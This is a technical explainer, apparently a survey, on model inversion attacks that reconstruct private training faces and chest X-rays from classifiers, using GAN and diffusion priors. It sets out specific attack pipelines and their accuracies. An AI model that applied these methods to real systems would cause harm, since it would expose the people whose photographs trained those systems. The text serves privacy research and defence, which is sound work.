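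The discriminator term mostly penalises the generator's mistakes, such as a smeared ear, and depends little on how common a face is. Suppose that a picture has density $p$ among real photographs and density $q$ among generated ones. In the standard GAN, where $D$ estimates the probability that a picture is real, the best possible discriminator returns $p/(p+q)$. If the generator has learned the real distribution perfectly, this is ½ for every picture and the term has no effect. The prior term from Bayes' rule, $-\log p(x)$, would instead penalise rare faces more than common ones.

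A penalty on the latent vector comes closer to that. Since the generator takes its inputs from a normal distribution,

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

and an unusual latent vector costs more than an ordinary one. This is the density of the vector, not of the picture, so it brings back the problem that the most probable answer depends on how one represents the image. Wang and colleagues use a penalty of this kind on a whole distribution of latent vectors.

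In *Plug & Play Attacks* (PPA), Struppek and colleagues searched a ready-made generator without a discriminator term, because they expected the term to pull the pictures towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. When they added it to an attack on a recogniser of 530 actors, accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, while the Fréchet distance improved only from 46.3 to 45.6. They report one version of the term, so a smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less. With a strong generator, though, the hard constraint of searching only the generator's outputs seems to provide nearly all the benefit.

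Searching the inputs of an image generator can still produce the wrong face. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that look unlike the target person and unlike one another, each with a confidence close to 1. An attacker who saw only the scores could not tell these faces from a good likeness. When the team randomly cropped and resized the images, the average confidence dropped to nearly 0.

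### What happens to the gradient

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Peng, Han and colleagues, gives a geometric account of why searching a generator's inputs works so much better than searching pixels. Let the picture have $d$ numbers and the latent vector $k$. The Jacobian $J$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, whose entries give the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient that the search follows is

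$$\nabla_z L = J^\top \nabla_x L$$

A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the latent vector by $-\eta J^\top \nabla_x L$, and so changes the picture by approximately

$$-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L$$

The columns of $J$ are the directions in which the generator can change its current picture. They span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the generator's surface at that point. Any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to all the columns gives zero when multiplied by $J^\top$, so it does not affect the picture.

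A two-pixel example shows this. If a generator has a single input and draws only pictures whose pixels match, $G(z) = (z, z)$, then $J$ is the column (1, 1). A loss gradient of (5, −3) is the sum of (1, 1), which runs along the line of pictures the generator can draw, and (4, −4), which pushes the pixels apart and is the two-pixel version of static. Multiplying the gradient by $J^\top$ gives 5 − 3 = 2, and multiplying that by $J$ gives (2, 2). This removes the static but doubles the part along the line, because $JJ^\top$ also stretches what it keeps. With many latent numbers, $JJ^\top$ gives more weight to the directions in which the picture responds most strongly.

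To measure how much of the gradient survives, Peng and colleagues replace $JJ^\top$ by the exact projection $P$ onto the tangent space, which does not stretch, and define the alignment score

$$\frac{\|P\, \nabla_x L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}$$

It ranges from 0, when the gradient is perpendicular to the surface, to 1, when the gradient is tangent to the surface. In the two-pixel example, the value is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{34}$, or about 0.24.

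A random direction has some component along the surface. On average, its squared length spreads evenly over the $d$ dimensions, so a share of $k/d$ falls within the tangent space and the score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a generator with 512 inputs that produces 224 by 224 pixel images in three colours, $k = 512$ and $d = 150{,}528$, so this baseline is about 0.06. With 100 inputs and 64 by 64 pixel images, it is about 0.09.

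Ordinarily trained face recognisers scored only slightly above these baselines, and the score stayed low throughout the search while the confidence rose steadily. At a score of 0.06, about 0.3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the generator's surface. A latent search follows only that small part, whereas a pixel search follows the whole gradient and therefore ends in static. Because the surface consists of images the generator can draw, not real faces, the projection discards any feature of the target person that the generator cannot draw, along with the noise.

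Peng and colleagues also suggested that a classifier is easier to invert when its gradients align better with the surface. They tested this by training classifiers to recognise 100 celebrities, with an extra reward for alignment. To find the surface near each training photograph, they used an autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. This autoencoder describes a small picture with 256 numbers, so the baseline is $\sqrt{256/12{,}288}$, or 0.14. They attacked the classifiers with an improved version of GMI.

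| Model | Alignment in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Models A and B leaked slightly more than the ordinary model, although they recognised people less well. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, because attacks are usually weaker on models with lower test accuracy. But the gain was under three points even with almost double the alignment, and the team attacked each model only once. In model C, the loss of accuracy outweighed any gain from alignment.

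To save time in training, Peng and colleagues reward the alignment of the sum of all the classes' gradients. They offer a proof that this is never greater than the average alignment of the separate gradients, but that is false in general. The gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each have an alignment of 0.6 with the horizontal axis, but their sum has an alignment of 1. This error doesn't invalidate the experiment, since the alignment measured during the attacks did rise for model B.

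AlignMI, mentioned earlier, gave a more useful result. It averages the gradient over altered copies of the current picture (50 in these tests), so patterns that differ from copy to copy cancel out. Peng and colleagues tested it in six high-resolution attacks based on PPA, altering the copies either with noise or with small crops, flips and rotations. Noise raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and the small transformations by 5 to 13. Against one classifier that recognises actors, accuracy rose from 82% to 84% with noise and to 94% with transformations. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long.

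Results on 64 by 64 pictures were less consistent. The transformations added 2 to 11 points to the improved GMI, but they changed KEDMI's accuracy by less than a point, and the search could take 18 times as long. Both kinds of averaging raised the alignment score, but this doesn't show that alignment caused the gains, because a picture that has to score well under many crops is also less likely to depend on a quirk of one network. The difference between the two kinds of averaging suggests that alignment isn't the only cause. Peng and colleagues think noise helps less because the classifiers weren't trained on noisy pictures and become less confident on them.

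### Training the generator to suit the target model

GMI's generator learns mostly about faces in general, because its training uses the target model only in the diversity term, which spreads the generated faces apart. Chen and colleagues made more use of the target model in KEDMI. Before training the generator, they ran every public photograph through the target model and recorded its confidences for all $K$ private people. A photograph of a stranger might get 0.3 for one person and 0.1 for another. Their discriminator has $K + 1$ outputs, one for each private person and one for "generated", and is trained both to predict those confidences and to detect generated images.

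The generator is trained to match the average features that real photographs produce inside the discriminator. Those features now include whatever helps predict the target model's response, so the generator has to keep such details in its pictures. Chen and colleagues also added a small reward for pictures on which the prediction is confident, because the target model is usually confident about its own training data.

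They measured the effect of each change on VGG16. GMI reached 21% accuracy. The new discriminator alone brought it to 35%, and the reward for confident pictures to 43%. Keeping the old generator but searching for a distribution of latent vectors instead of a single one gave 47%, and all the changes together gave 72%. The generator's training and the search therefore contributed about equally. To check that the generator was not copying similar faces from the public photographs, they compared each reconstruction with the closest ones, and the reconstructions were new faces. When the attacker had three classifiers trained on the same people, accuracy rose to 95%.

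In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Yuan and colleagues made the generator's dependence on the target explicit. Their attack, PLG-MI, works as follows:

1. Run all the public photographs through the target model. For each private person, take the 30 photographs with the highest score for that person and label them with that person's name. For 1,000 people this gives 30,000 labelled photographs, some of which may appear under several names.
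2. Train a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a name as well as a latent vector, on these photographs. Add a term to the generator's loss that rewards pictures which the target model assigns to the requested name.
3. To attack a person, fix the name and search only the latent vector, using the max-margin loss on two randomly altered copies of each picture.

If the target is a young white man with blond hair, most of the 30 strangers will be blond and white too. The generator learns to draw such faces for that name, so the search no longer covers people of every appearance. Yuan and colleagues found that the selected photographs usually match the target's sex, hair colour and skin tone but are clearly of other people. The finer details have to come from the later stages, where the target model's score guides the generator and the search.

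PLG-MI reached 97% on VGG16 and 99% to 100% on the two other networks. In the same tests on VGG16, KEDMI reached 63% and GMI reached 21%. Surprisingly, with actors' photographs as the public data, a generator trained using VGG16 reached 81% against ResNet-152, while one trained using ResNet-152 itself reached 68%. The gain from using a different classifier is probably the same benefit that Nguyen and colleagues got from distilled models. The result also means that an attacker can reuse one generator against several classifiers of the same people.

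In the Bayesian reading, the prior describes faces without using the classifier. Both attacks train the generator on the classifier's outputs, so the prior already contains evidence about the target person, and the score term counts that evidence again. In the two-pixel example, this double counting moved the reconstruction from (3, 4) to (6, 8), past the average picture and further from everyone else. An evaluator that only has to pick the right name would still identify such an exaggerated face correctly, so attack accuracy alone cannot show whether double counting occurs.

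### Using a ready-made generator

For PPA, Struppek and colleagues instead used a StyleGAN2 already trained on FFHQ, unchanged, against every target. Making 200 candidate pictures of one person took about five minutes on one graphics processor. With the same generator, the simpler version of the attack by Wang and colleagues took about 35 minutes per person, and the other version took two hours.

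PPA first draws 2,000 random latent vectors and keeps the 200 whose pictures get the highest confidence for the target person. It then adjusts StyleGAN2's internal settings, not its 512 inputs, by following the gradient of the Poincaré loss. At each step it randomly crops and resizes the picture before passing it to the target model. Finally, it applies the selection described earlier, with 100 random crops of each result, and keeps the best 50. The table shows how attack accuracy on the recogniser of 530 actors changed when Struppek and colleagues altered one part at a time.

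| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94% |
| No random cropping during the search | 92% |
| No selection of starting vectors | 90% |
| No selection of finished pictures | 80% |
| Cross-entropy instead of the Poincaré loss | 76% |
| BigGAN, a different generator, instead of StyleGAN2 | 58% |

The generator matters most, although Struppek and colleagues think that more careful training of BigGAN would have narrowed the gap, since its pictures were visibly worse. Zhou and colleagues also judge that, across the field, reconstruction quality depends on the strength of the generator and on how much the target model reveals. The final selection adds 14 points by discarding three pictures in four. An attacker can do the same, because the selection needs only the target model, but it means that PPA's headline accuracy describes its best results.

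The internal settings give the search more freedom than the 512 inputs, which loosens the hard constraint. At the resolution Liu and colleagues used, the generator has 14 lists of 512 settings, or 7,168 numbers, which helps explain why their search without gradients failed there.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, loosened the limits on the search further. StyleGAN2 builds a picture in blocks. The early blocks control pose and face shape, and the later ones control finer detail. Their attack, IF-GMI, begins like PPA. It then adjusts the first block's output directly, together with the settings, passes the result to the next block, and repeats. The search can therefore reach pictures that no choice of settings would produce.

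To keep the pictures realistic, Qiu and colleagues limit how far each block's numbers may move from their starting values, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. This caps the prior term instead of penalising it. On a classifier of celebrities, removing the limit lowered attack accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.5%, whereas removing the search between blocks lowered it to 80.3%. The number of blocks searched probably does more to keep the faces realistic. In one test accuracy peaked at three blocks, and Qiu and colleagues expect a search of later blocks to fit fine details to the target model's quirks. They chose the number by comparing attack accuracy on ten people for each pair of data sets. This requires an evaluator trained on the private photographs, which a real attacker would not have.

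PPDG-MI, also from 2024, changes the generator. According to Peng and colleagues, the attacker runs an ordinary attack and then fine-tunes the generator on the reconstructions, which brings its images closer to the private data. Before the attack, KEDMI and PLG-MI shape the set of images the generator can produce. IF-GMI searches outside that set, and PPDG-MI changes it after a first attack. PPDG-MI presumably depends on a first round that gets most faces roughly right, because training on wrong faces would move the generator in the wrong direction.

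### When the public photographs are of the wrong kind

In most of the tests so far, the attacker's public photographs came from the same collection as the private ones but showed different people. The two sets have the same cropping and lighting and show people with the same kind of fame, which makes the attack look better than it is. Yuan and colleagues repeated their attacks on a VGG16 classifier of 1,000 CelebA people with public data from FFHQ and from FaceScrub, a collection of actors' pictures from the web. The table shows attack accuracy in per cent.

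| Attack | Other people in CelebA | FFHQ | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| KEDMI | 63 | 34 | 5 |
| PLG-MI | 97 | 89 | 55 |

Chen and colleagues measured a similar fall for KEDMI, from 72% to 36% and 13%. They blame the low resolution, poor lighting and partly hidden faces in FaceScrub. PLG-MI holds up better but is less reliable than it appears from the table. It reached only 32% when Peng and colleagues ran it with FaceScrub on a different celebrity classifier, using a much shorter search.

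The amount of public data seems to matter less than its kind. When Zhang and colleagues cut their public collection from 1,000 people to 100, accuracy fell by only about six or seven points. When they switched to PubFig83, which contains more people in sunglasses, accuracy against VGG16 fell from 78% to 48%. Rotating the faces so that the eyes were level and cropping away the background brought it back to 67%, so much of the drop came from pose and framing, which an attacker can fix. Their figures match those for an attacker who also has a photograph of the target with the middle of the face covered, so an attack from the name alone would probably lose more accuracy.

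PPA also adjusts for framing. FFHQ pictures show the whole head and some background, while the private photographs show little more than the face, so the attacker crops each generated picture before scoring it. Removing the central crop lowered accuracy from 94% to 84%. The attacker therefore needs a rough idea of how the private photographs look, or must try several croppings and compare the results.

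Paintings are a harder test. MetFaces contains 1,336 faces from works of art in the Metropolitan Museum. Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier of actors, using generators trained on FFHQ and on MetFaces. They first enlarged the older attacks' generators to produce images of 256 by 256 pixels. Attack accuracy is again in per cent.

| Attack | FFHQ photographs | MetFaces art |
|---|---|---|
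| GMI | 13 | 4 |
| KEDMI | 13 | 0.3 |
| PLG-MI | 76 | 44 |
| PPA | 96 | 63 |
| IF-GMI | 98 | 95 |

KEDMI was no better than GMI here, although it was two to four times as accurate on small pictures. Struppek and colleagues also saw this and suspect that when the public and private photographs differ, training a generator towards the target model favours faces that fool the model. PPA lost a third of its accuracy with the paintings and more on celebrities, falling from 83% to 37% against one CelebA classifier. Struppek and colleagues found that it recovered the features of some people but not others, probably because the museum's faces are too few and too alike.

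IF-GMI lost only three points, and against a CelebA classifier it fell from 91% to 78%, while PPA fell from 81% to 40%. As a set, its pictures were no closer to real photographs than PPA's, with a Fréchet distance of 68 against 63. But the distance between each picture and the target person's nearest private photograph, measured by a separate face recogniser, fell from 1.04 to 0.84. The extra freedom evidently lets the search move away from the faces in the paintings and closer to the target person.

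Struppek and colleagues also attacked classifiers of dog breeds with a generator trained on frontal portraits of dogs, although the private photographs showed whole scenes. Attack accuracy was 92% to 95%. This test is weaker than it seems, because the two collections share some breeds, and an attacker with public pictures of a breed hardly needs the classifier to learn what it looks like. None of these experiments changes only the population, for example by attacking a classifier of elderly people with a generator trained only on young people, while keeping the camera and cropping the same.

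Some attackers have no suitable public data. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) makes this objection to using generators in the related attack on shared gradients. GIFD, a gradient attack that searches the features between a generator's blocks much as IF-GMI does, tolerates a larger mismatch between public and target data but still needs a generator that is useful for the target's kind of image.

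Inversion can fail when the target class lies outside the generator's range, as experiments with handwritten digits show. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only pictures of 5 to 9. When the target was 0, GMI tended to produce a 6, the closest digit its generator could draw. The classifier, which had not been trained on 6s, labelled it a 0 with high confidence. An evaluator trained on all ten digits assigned the intended label in only 8% of cases. With the same public digits, KEDMI produced recognisable zeros and reached 68%, presumably because its generator had learned which strokes the classifier responds to. Zhang and colleagues had reported 80% for GMI when the classifier was trained on 5 to 9 and the public pictures showed 0 to 4, after they enlarged the public set with blends of its own pictures. The outcome thus depends heavily on whether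 the public data contain the parts needed to draw the target class, and the attacker cannot tell from the classifier's confidence when those parts are missing.

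## One best image or a distribution of images

Each run of the attacks described so far returns a single picture, the one with the lowest sum of score term and prior term that the search could find. Under the Bayesian reading, this is an estimate of the most probable picture given the class. In high dimensions, the most probable picture is usually not typical of the class.

### Why the peak is untypical

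If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row. That sequence is about a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 heads, but there are about $10^{20}$ sequences with 80 heads, so the count almost always ends up near 80. A tutorial from the statistical software project Stan includes a million simulated runs of this experiment, and none had more than 96 heads.

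Gaussian distributions behave the same way. Let $N(0, I)$ be the distribution of $d$ independent numbers, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density peaks at 0. The squared distance of a draw from the peak is a sum of $d$ squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 however large $d$ is. A typical image generator has 512 inputs, so draws lie about 22.6 from the peak, and 99% of them lie between 20.8 and 24.5. The density at the peak is about $10^{111}$ times the density at a typical draw, but practically no draw lands near the peak because the region around it has so little volume.

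The latent penalty $\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ pulls a search towards this empty centre. If the target model's confidence depends on only 12 of the 512 latent numbers, then for any positive $\lambda$ the most probable vector has a 0 in each of the other 500 places. A random vector that fits the class has ordinary random values there and a length of over 22. The generator almost never received a vector like the most probable one in training. The picture it makes from that vector is likely to be bland, with a middling value for everything that doesn't affect the score, such as the lighting or the hair.

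In the two-pixel example, the reconstruction at $\lambda = 1$ was exactly the average picture of the person. With two pixels, many of the person's pictures lie close to the average. But if the 10,304 pixels of a face photograph each varied independently by 0.1, every photograph would lie about 10 away from the average.

Attackers who use no latent penalty avoid the centre of the latent space largely by accident. A latent coordinate that doesn't affect the score has a gradient of zero, so it keeps its random starting value. Different starting points therefore give different images, but the variation among them is a poor guide to how the person's photographs vary.

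### Searching for a distribution

Wang and colleagues search for the variety directly. Their attack, variational model inversion (VMI), looks for a distribution $q$ of pictures as close as possible to $p(x \mid c)$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over pictures drawn from $q$. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With $p(x \mid c)$ in the place of $p(x)$, Bayes' rule splits it into three parts:

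$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(c \mid x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log p(c)$$

The last part doesn't depend on $q$, so the attacker can drop it. The first is the cross-entropy score term, averaged over $q$. The KL term takes the place of the prior term, and it contains the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(x)\right] - H(q)$$

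Here $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$ is the entropy, which is large when $q$ is spread out and so keeps $q$ from collapsing to a point. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its weight on the single picture with the lowest sum, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value being averaged.

As before, a weight on the prior part allows for a miscalibrated classifier or an unreliable prior:

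$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(c \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

(Wang and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\lambda$.) The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{1/\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $q$ concentrates on the pictures with the highest confidence. As it grows, $q$ approaches the prior, and the attacker gets faces of random people. In the two-pixel example, take the log-likelihood ratio as the score and the density of everyone else's pictures as the prior. Then $q$ is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the earlier reconstruction, $\mu/\lambda$.

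In practice, $q$ is a distribution of latent vectors, and the KL term compares it with $N(0, I)$, the distribution of the generator's inputs in training. This divergence is never smaller than the one between the resulting pictures, so the attacker minimises an upper bound. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for a latent number, that number adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right)$$

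The term $m^2/2$ is the familiar latent penalty. The rest is 0 at $s = 1$ and grows without limit as $s$ shrinks toward 0. At $s = 0.1$ it is about 1.8 per latent dimension, or about 925 summed over 512 dimensions.

### Faces and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues tried Gaussians and normalizing flows, which are networks that turn draws from a simple distribution into draws from a more complicated one through invertible steps. Because each step is invertible, the attacker can compute the density of every draw, which the KL term requires. Their generator was a StyleGAN, which builds a 64-by-64-pixel face in ten layers and normally feeds every layer the same vector. The attack gives each layer its own vector and flow, and averages the KL term over the layers. After the search, the distributions for the early layers, which mostly control facial features, were generally further from $N(0, I)$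 than those for the later layers.

The table shows results against a classifier of 1,000 celebrities. Diversity is measured separately for each person, as the average of two estimates of how much of that person's real photographs the generated pictures cover. A lower Fréchet distance is better.

| Attack | $\lambda$ | Attack accuracy | Diversity | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 7% | 0.52 | 43 |
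| VMI, Gaussians | 0 | 57% | 0.60 | 17 |
| VMI, Gaussians | 0.001 | 56% | 0.61 | 16 |
| VMI, Gaussians | 0.1 | 23% | 0.70 | 13 |
| VMI, flows | 0 | 58% | 0.54 | 17 |
| VMI, flows | 0.001 | 55% | 0.56 | 17 |
| VMI, flows | 0.1 | 39% | 0.59 | 21 |

The 7% comes from Wang and colleagues' own reimplementation, which used a weaker generator. VMI reached at most 37% with that generator, so StyleGAN accounts for a good part of the gain. In their summary, a larger $\lambda$ increases diversity and realism but lowers accuracy, yet with flows the realism got worse.

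At $\lambda = 0$ nothing in the objective prevents a collapse to one picture, yet diversity was hardly lower than at 0.001, presumably because the search stops long before the collapse. All these values of $\lambda$ are also far below 1, the value from Bayes' rule. The loss averages over ten layers, so a weight of 0.1 on the average equals a weight of 0.01 on the sum.

For the X-rays, the classes were eight lung and heart conditions. Attack accuracy was 28% for Zhang and colleagues' method, 54% for VMI with Gaussians and 69% for VMI with flows. The flows' images were much more alike, with a diversity of 0.09 against 0.38, and less realistic, with a Fréchet distance of 123 against 64. The evaluator classified only 50% of real test scans correctly, compared with 69% of the flows' reconstructions, which probably exaggerate the signs of each disease.

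### A Gaussian without an entropy term

In KEDMI, Chen and colleagues had already searched for a distribution. For each person the attack adjusts a Gaussian over latent vectors, with learnable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To make the loss differentiable in both, the program draws $\epsilon$ from $N(0, I)$ and uses the vector

$$z = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$$

The search starts at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and runs for 1,500 steps. It averages a cross-entropy score term and a discriminator term over the draws. The score term has a weight of 100, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 0.01$ in the notation used here. This change alone more than doubled the accuracy on one network.

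The loss has no entropy or KL term, so its minimum is a single point, as Wang and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues' reconstructions still vary in pose, expression, hair and beard because the search stops before it has removed all of the starting spread. A longer search would probably remove more. The gain in accuracy may instead come from averaging the loss over many draws, which favours regions where neighbouring faces also score well and so makes it harder to exploit a chance feature of one image.

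### How a diffusion model draws a picture

Diffusion models produce pictures by removing noise. In training, the program takes a photograph $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, so $x_t$ goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until $t = 0$.

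The predicted noise also estimates the slope of the density. If $p_t$ is the density of pictures at noise level $t$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x, t)}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

so the more probable pictures lie in the direction opposite to the noise. This gradient is what researchers on diffusion models call the "score". Unlike a classifier's score, it is a list with one entry per pixel, and no class is involved. For a single normally distributed pixel with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its value at a brightness of 2 is −2, which means that the density rises towards 0. To keep the two apart, the diffusion quantity is called the density gradient here.

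The fresh noise makes the results typical. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that targets high density, in effect by running the usual steps without fresh noise from some point on. The images tended to be blank when the fresh noise stopped at a high noise level, looked like cartoons when it stopped at a moderate level, and were blurry when it stopped at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. On face photographs, the model's likelihood estimates correlated at 97% with how little information an image contained. Maximising the density of real images therefore favours simple pictures, much as the smoothness penalties do.

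### Steering with the classifier's gradient

Bayes' rule holds at each noise level, and taking gradients removes the constant:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

An attacker can therefore take an ordinary diffusion model and add the gradient of a classifier's log-confidence at every step. This is classifier guidance, which *DRAG* (2025), an attack that reconstructs data with a guided diffusion model, credits to Dhariwal and Nichol. A guidance scale $w$ multiplies the added gradient:

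$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) + w\, \nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

This is the gradient of $\log\big[p_t(x)\, p_t(c \mid x)^w\big]$. In the solution of the VMI objective, the confidence is raised to the power $1/\lambda$, so $w$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and a guidance scale of 10 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.1$. In the two-pixel example, guidance with the log-likelihood ratio at $w = 2$ centres the samples on (6, 8), as VMI does at $\lambda = ½$.

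For real images and $w \neq 1$, the correspondence is only approximate. The confidence for a noisy image is an average over all the clean images that could have produced it, and raising that average to the power $w$ is not the same as averaging the clean images' confidences after raising each to the power $w$.

The target model learned from clean photographs, so its output on noisy images is of little use. *DRAG* therefore computes the guidance on the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean picture. It also clips the gradients and passes them through an optimiser such as Adam, because a single guidance step is not enough for a good reconstruction.

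### Training a diffusion model for one target

*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diff-MI, an attack that tailors a diffusion model to the target model. Like PLG-MI, Diff-MI first labels public photographs with the private names they best match according to the target model. It then trains a diffusion model to generate a face for a given name. Finally, it fine-tunes the name inputs and five of the network's layers by generating faces and feeding them to the target model. Fine-tuning all the layers ruins the generator, because the network no longer predicts noise.

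To reconstruct a person, Diff-MI does not sample in the usual way. It starts from static and adjusts the picture itself to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\right\|^2 + L(f(x), c)$$

while $t$ falls from high to low. The first part is a prior term, which is small when the diffusion model can predict the noise added to the picture. The second is a variant of the max-margin loss that compares the target logit with the 20 strongest rivals. A short direct search on the classifier follows. Diff-MI is thus closer to a search for one best image than to drawing from a distribution, though the random start and the random noise still give different pictures.

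The table shows attack accuracy, with the Fréchet distance in brackets. The face columns are for a VGG16 classifier of 1,000 celebrities. The last column is for a classifier of 14 chest conditions, with X-rays from another collection as the public data.

| Attack | Faces, other celebrities as public data | Faces, FFHQ as public data | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDMI | 63% (30) | 34% (37) | 51% (154) |
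| PLG-MI | 97% (33) | 87% (44) | 34% (120) |
| Diff-MI | 93% (24) | 78% (29) | 70% (74) |

PLG-MI is slightly more accurate on faces, but Diff-MI's pictures are more realistic. People comparing pairs of pictures chose Diff-MI's over PLG-MI's as more realistic 86% of the time and as closer to the real person 73% of the time. In the same tests with celebrity faces as public data, VMI had an even better Fréchet distance (21) but an accuracy of only 55%.

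Fine-tuning raised Diff-MI's accuracy from 76% to 93%, but people judged the images made without it more realistic in two out of three comparisons, and they chose those images as the better likeness slightly more often. The attacker also has to train a new diffusion model for each target. For the X-rays, this took 50,000 steps on two graphics processors, followed by fine-tuning.

### A fixed diffusion model and a small search radius

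*DiffMI*, an unrelated attack with nearly the same name, uses one ready-made diffusion model of faces against every target. Its results don't carry over directly to classifiers because it starts from a stored embedding rather than a class, but it shows how to search a diffusion model's inputs without leaving the typical region.

The input is the starting static, 196,608 numbers for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, so a typical input has a length of about 443. The attacker prepares a pool of 1,000 inputs, keeping only those whose numbers look normally distributed and whose pictures contain a clear face, then picks the three whose faces best match the target embedding. The search changes each of the three in turn, by a distance of at most 25 to 35, and stops when the face matches the target as closely as two real photographs of one person do. The limit acts as a ceiling on the prior term, except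 that it applies to the distance from a typical input and not from the peak. A change of 35 at right angles to the input lengthens it by only 1.4. Raising the limit from 35 to 40 improved the match rate from 84% to 86% and added visible noise.

The reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person in 84% of comparisons for one recogniser designed to resist inversion and 93% for another. These figures are somewhat inflated because they average over four recognisers, including the one attacked. When the target was ArcFace, a plain search of the inputs reached over 99% on ArcFace but 61% on FaceNet, while *DiffMI* reached 91% on FaceNet. Ten people shown reconstructions from one of the resistant systems picked the right person out of three about 80% of the time.

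Each picture took 98 to 256 seconds and at most 1,300 queries with gradients, after a one-off 2.7 hours to prepare the pool. A rival method that trains a decoder for each target scored only 0.2 points higher on ArcFace, after a day and a half on two processors and 6.4 million queries. Without gradients, *DiffMI* is much slower, and made 40% of the people recognisable after 20,000 queries.

In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work for an identity-verification company, tried *DiffMI* and other attacks on general image encoders such as CLIP, which were not trained to recognise faces. These encoders resisted inversion, but the team warns that the outcome depends on the prior and the attacker's budget, so a failed attack does not prove that an encoder is private.

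### Reading the spread

An observer can check whether the glasses on a reconstructed face came from the target model or from the prior by comparing a set of reconstructions with draws from the generator alone. If 6% of the generator's faces wear glasses and 90% of the reconstructions do, the target model's output has made glasses more likely. If 6% of both do, the output has contributed nothing about glasses, and the few pairs that appear come from the public photographs. The KL term makes this comparison for the whole distribution. For glasses alone, 90% against 6% gives about 3.2 bits.

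The comparison can still mislead, because features are correlated in the public data. Suppose the target model's output indicates only an old man. If old men in the public photographs often wear glasses, the share of images with glasses rises even though the model provides no evidence of glasses. A fairer baseline would be the generator's own pictures of old men.

The two-pixel example is an extreme case because the spread comes from the prior alone. The log-likelihood ratio is linear there, so it moves the centre of the cloud without changing its width. The width is right only because the person's pictures happen to vary as much as everyone else's. Softmax regression can produce only linear differences between logits, so with a Gaussian prior, two classes and the log-odds as the score, the spread would be the same even if the person's real photographs were nearly identical. Variation in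 pose or beard would then come from the public photographs and would not show how the person looked on different days.

A narrow spread can also mislead. A small $\lambda$ turns weak evidence into near-certainty; for example, $\lambda = 0.001$ raises the confidence to the power 1,000. A search without an entropy term narrows the spread regardless of the evidence. When the attacker has trained the generator on the target model's outputs, as in KEDMI, PLG-MI and Diff-MI, its unguided samples are not a neutral baseline, so the comparison needs a second generator trained only on the public photographs.

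## How the trade-off parameter shapes the reconstruction

Bayes' rule sets λ to 1, but attackers who search for faces mostly use much smaller values. Zhang and colleagues used the equivalent of 0.01, and Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.1. The effect of a given λ on the picture depends on the units of the two terms, the choice of score term, and how far the search can move. The two-pixel example is a good place to start because its reconstruction has a formula, $x^* = \mu/\lambda$.

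### From the average person to a caricature

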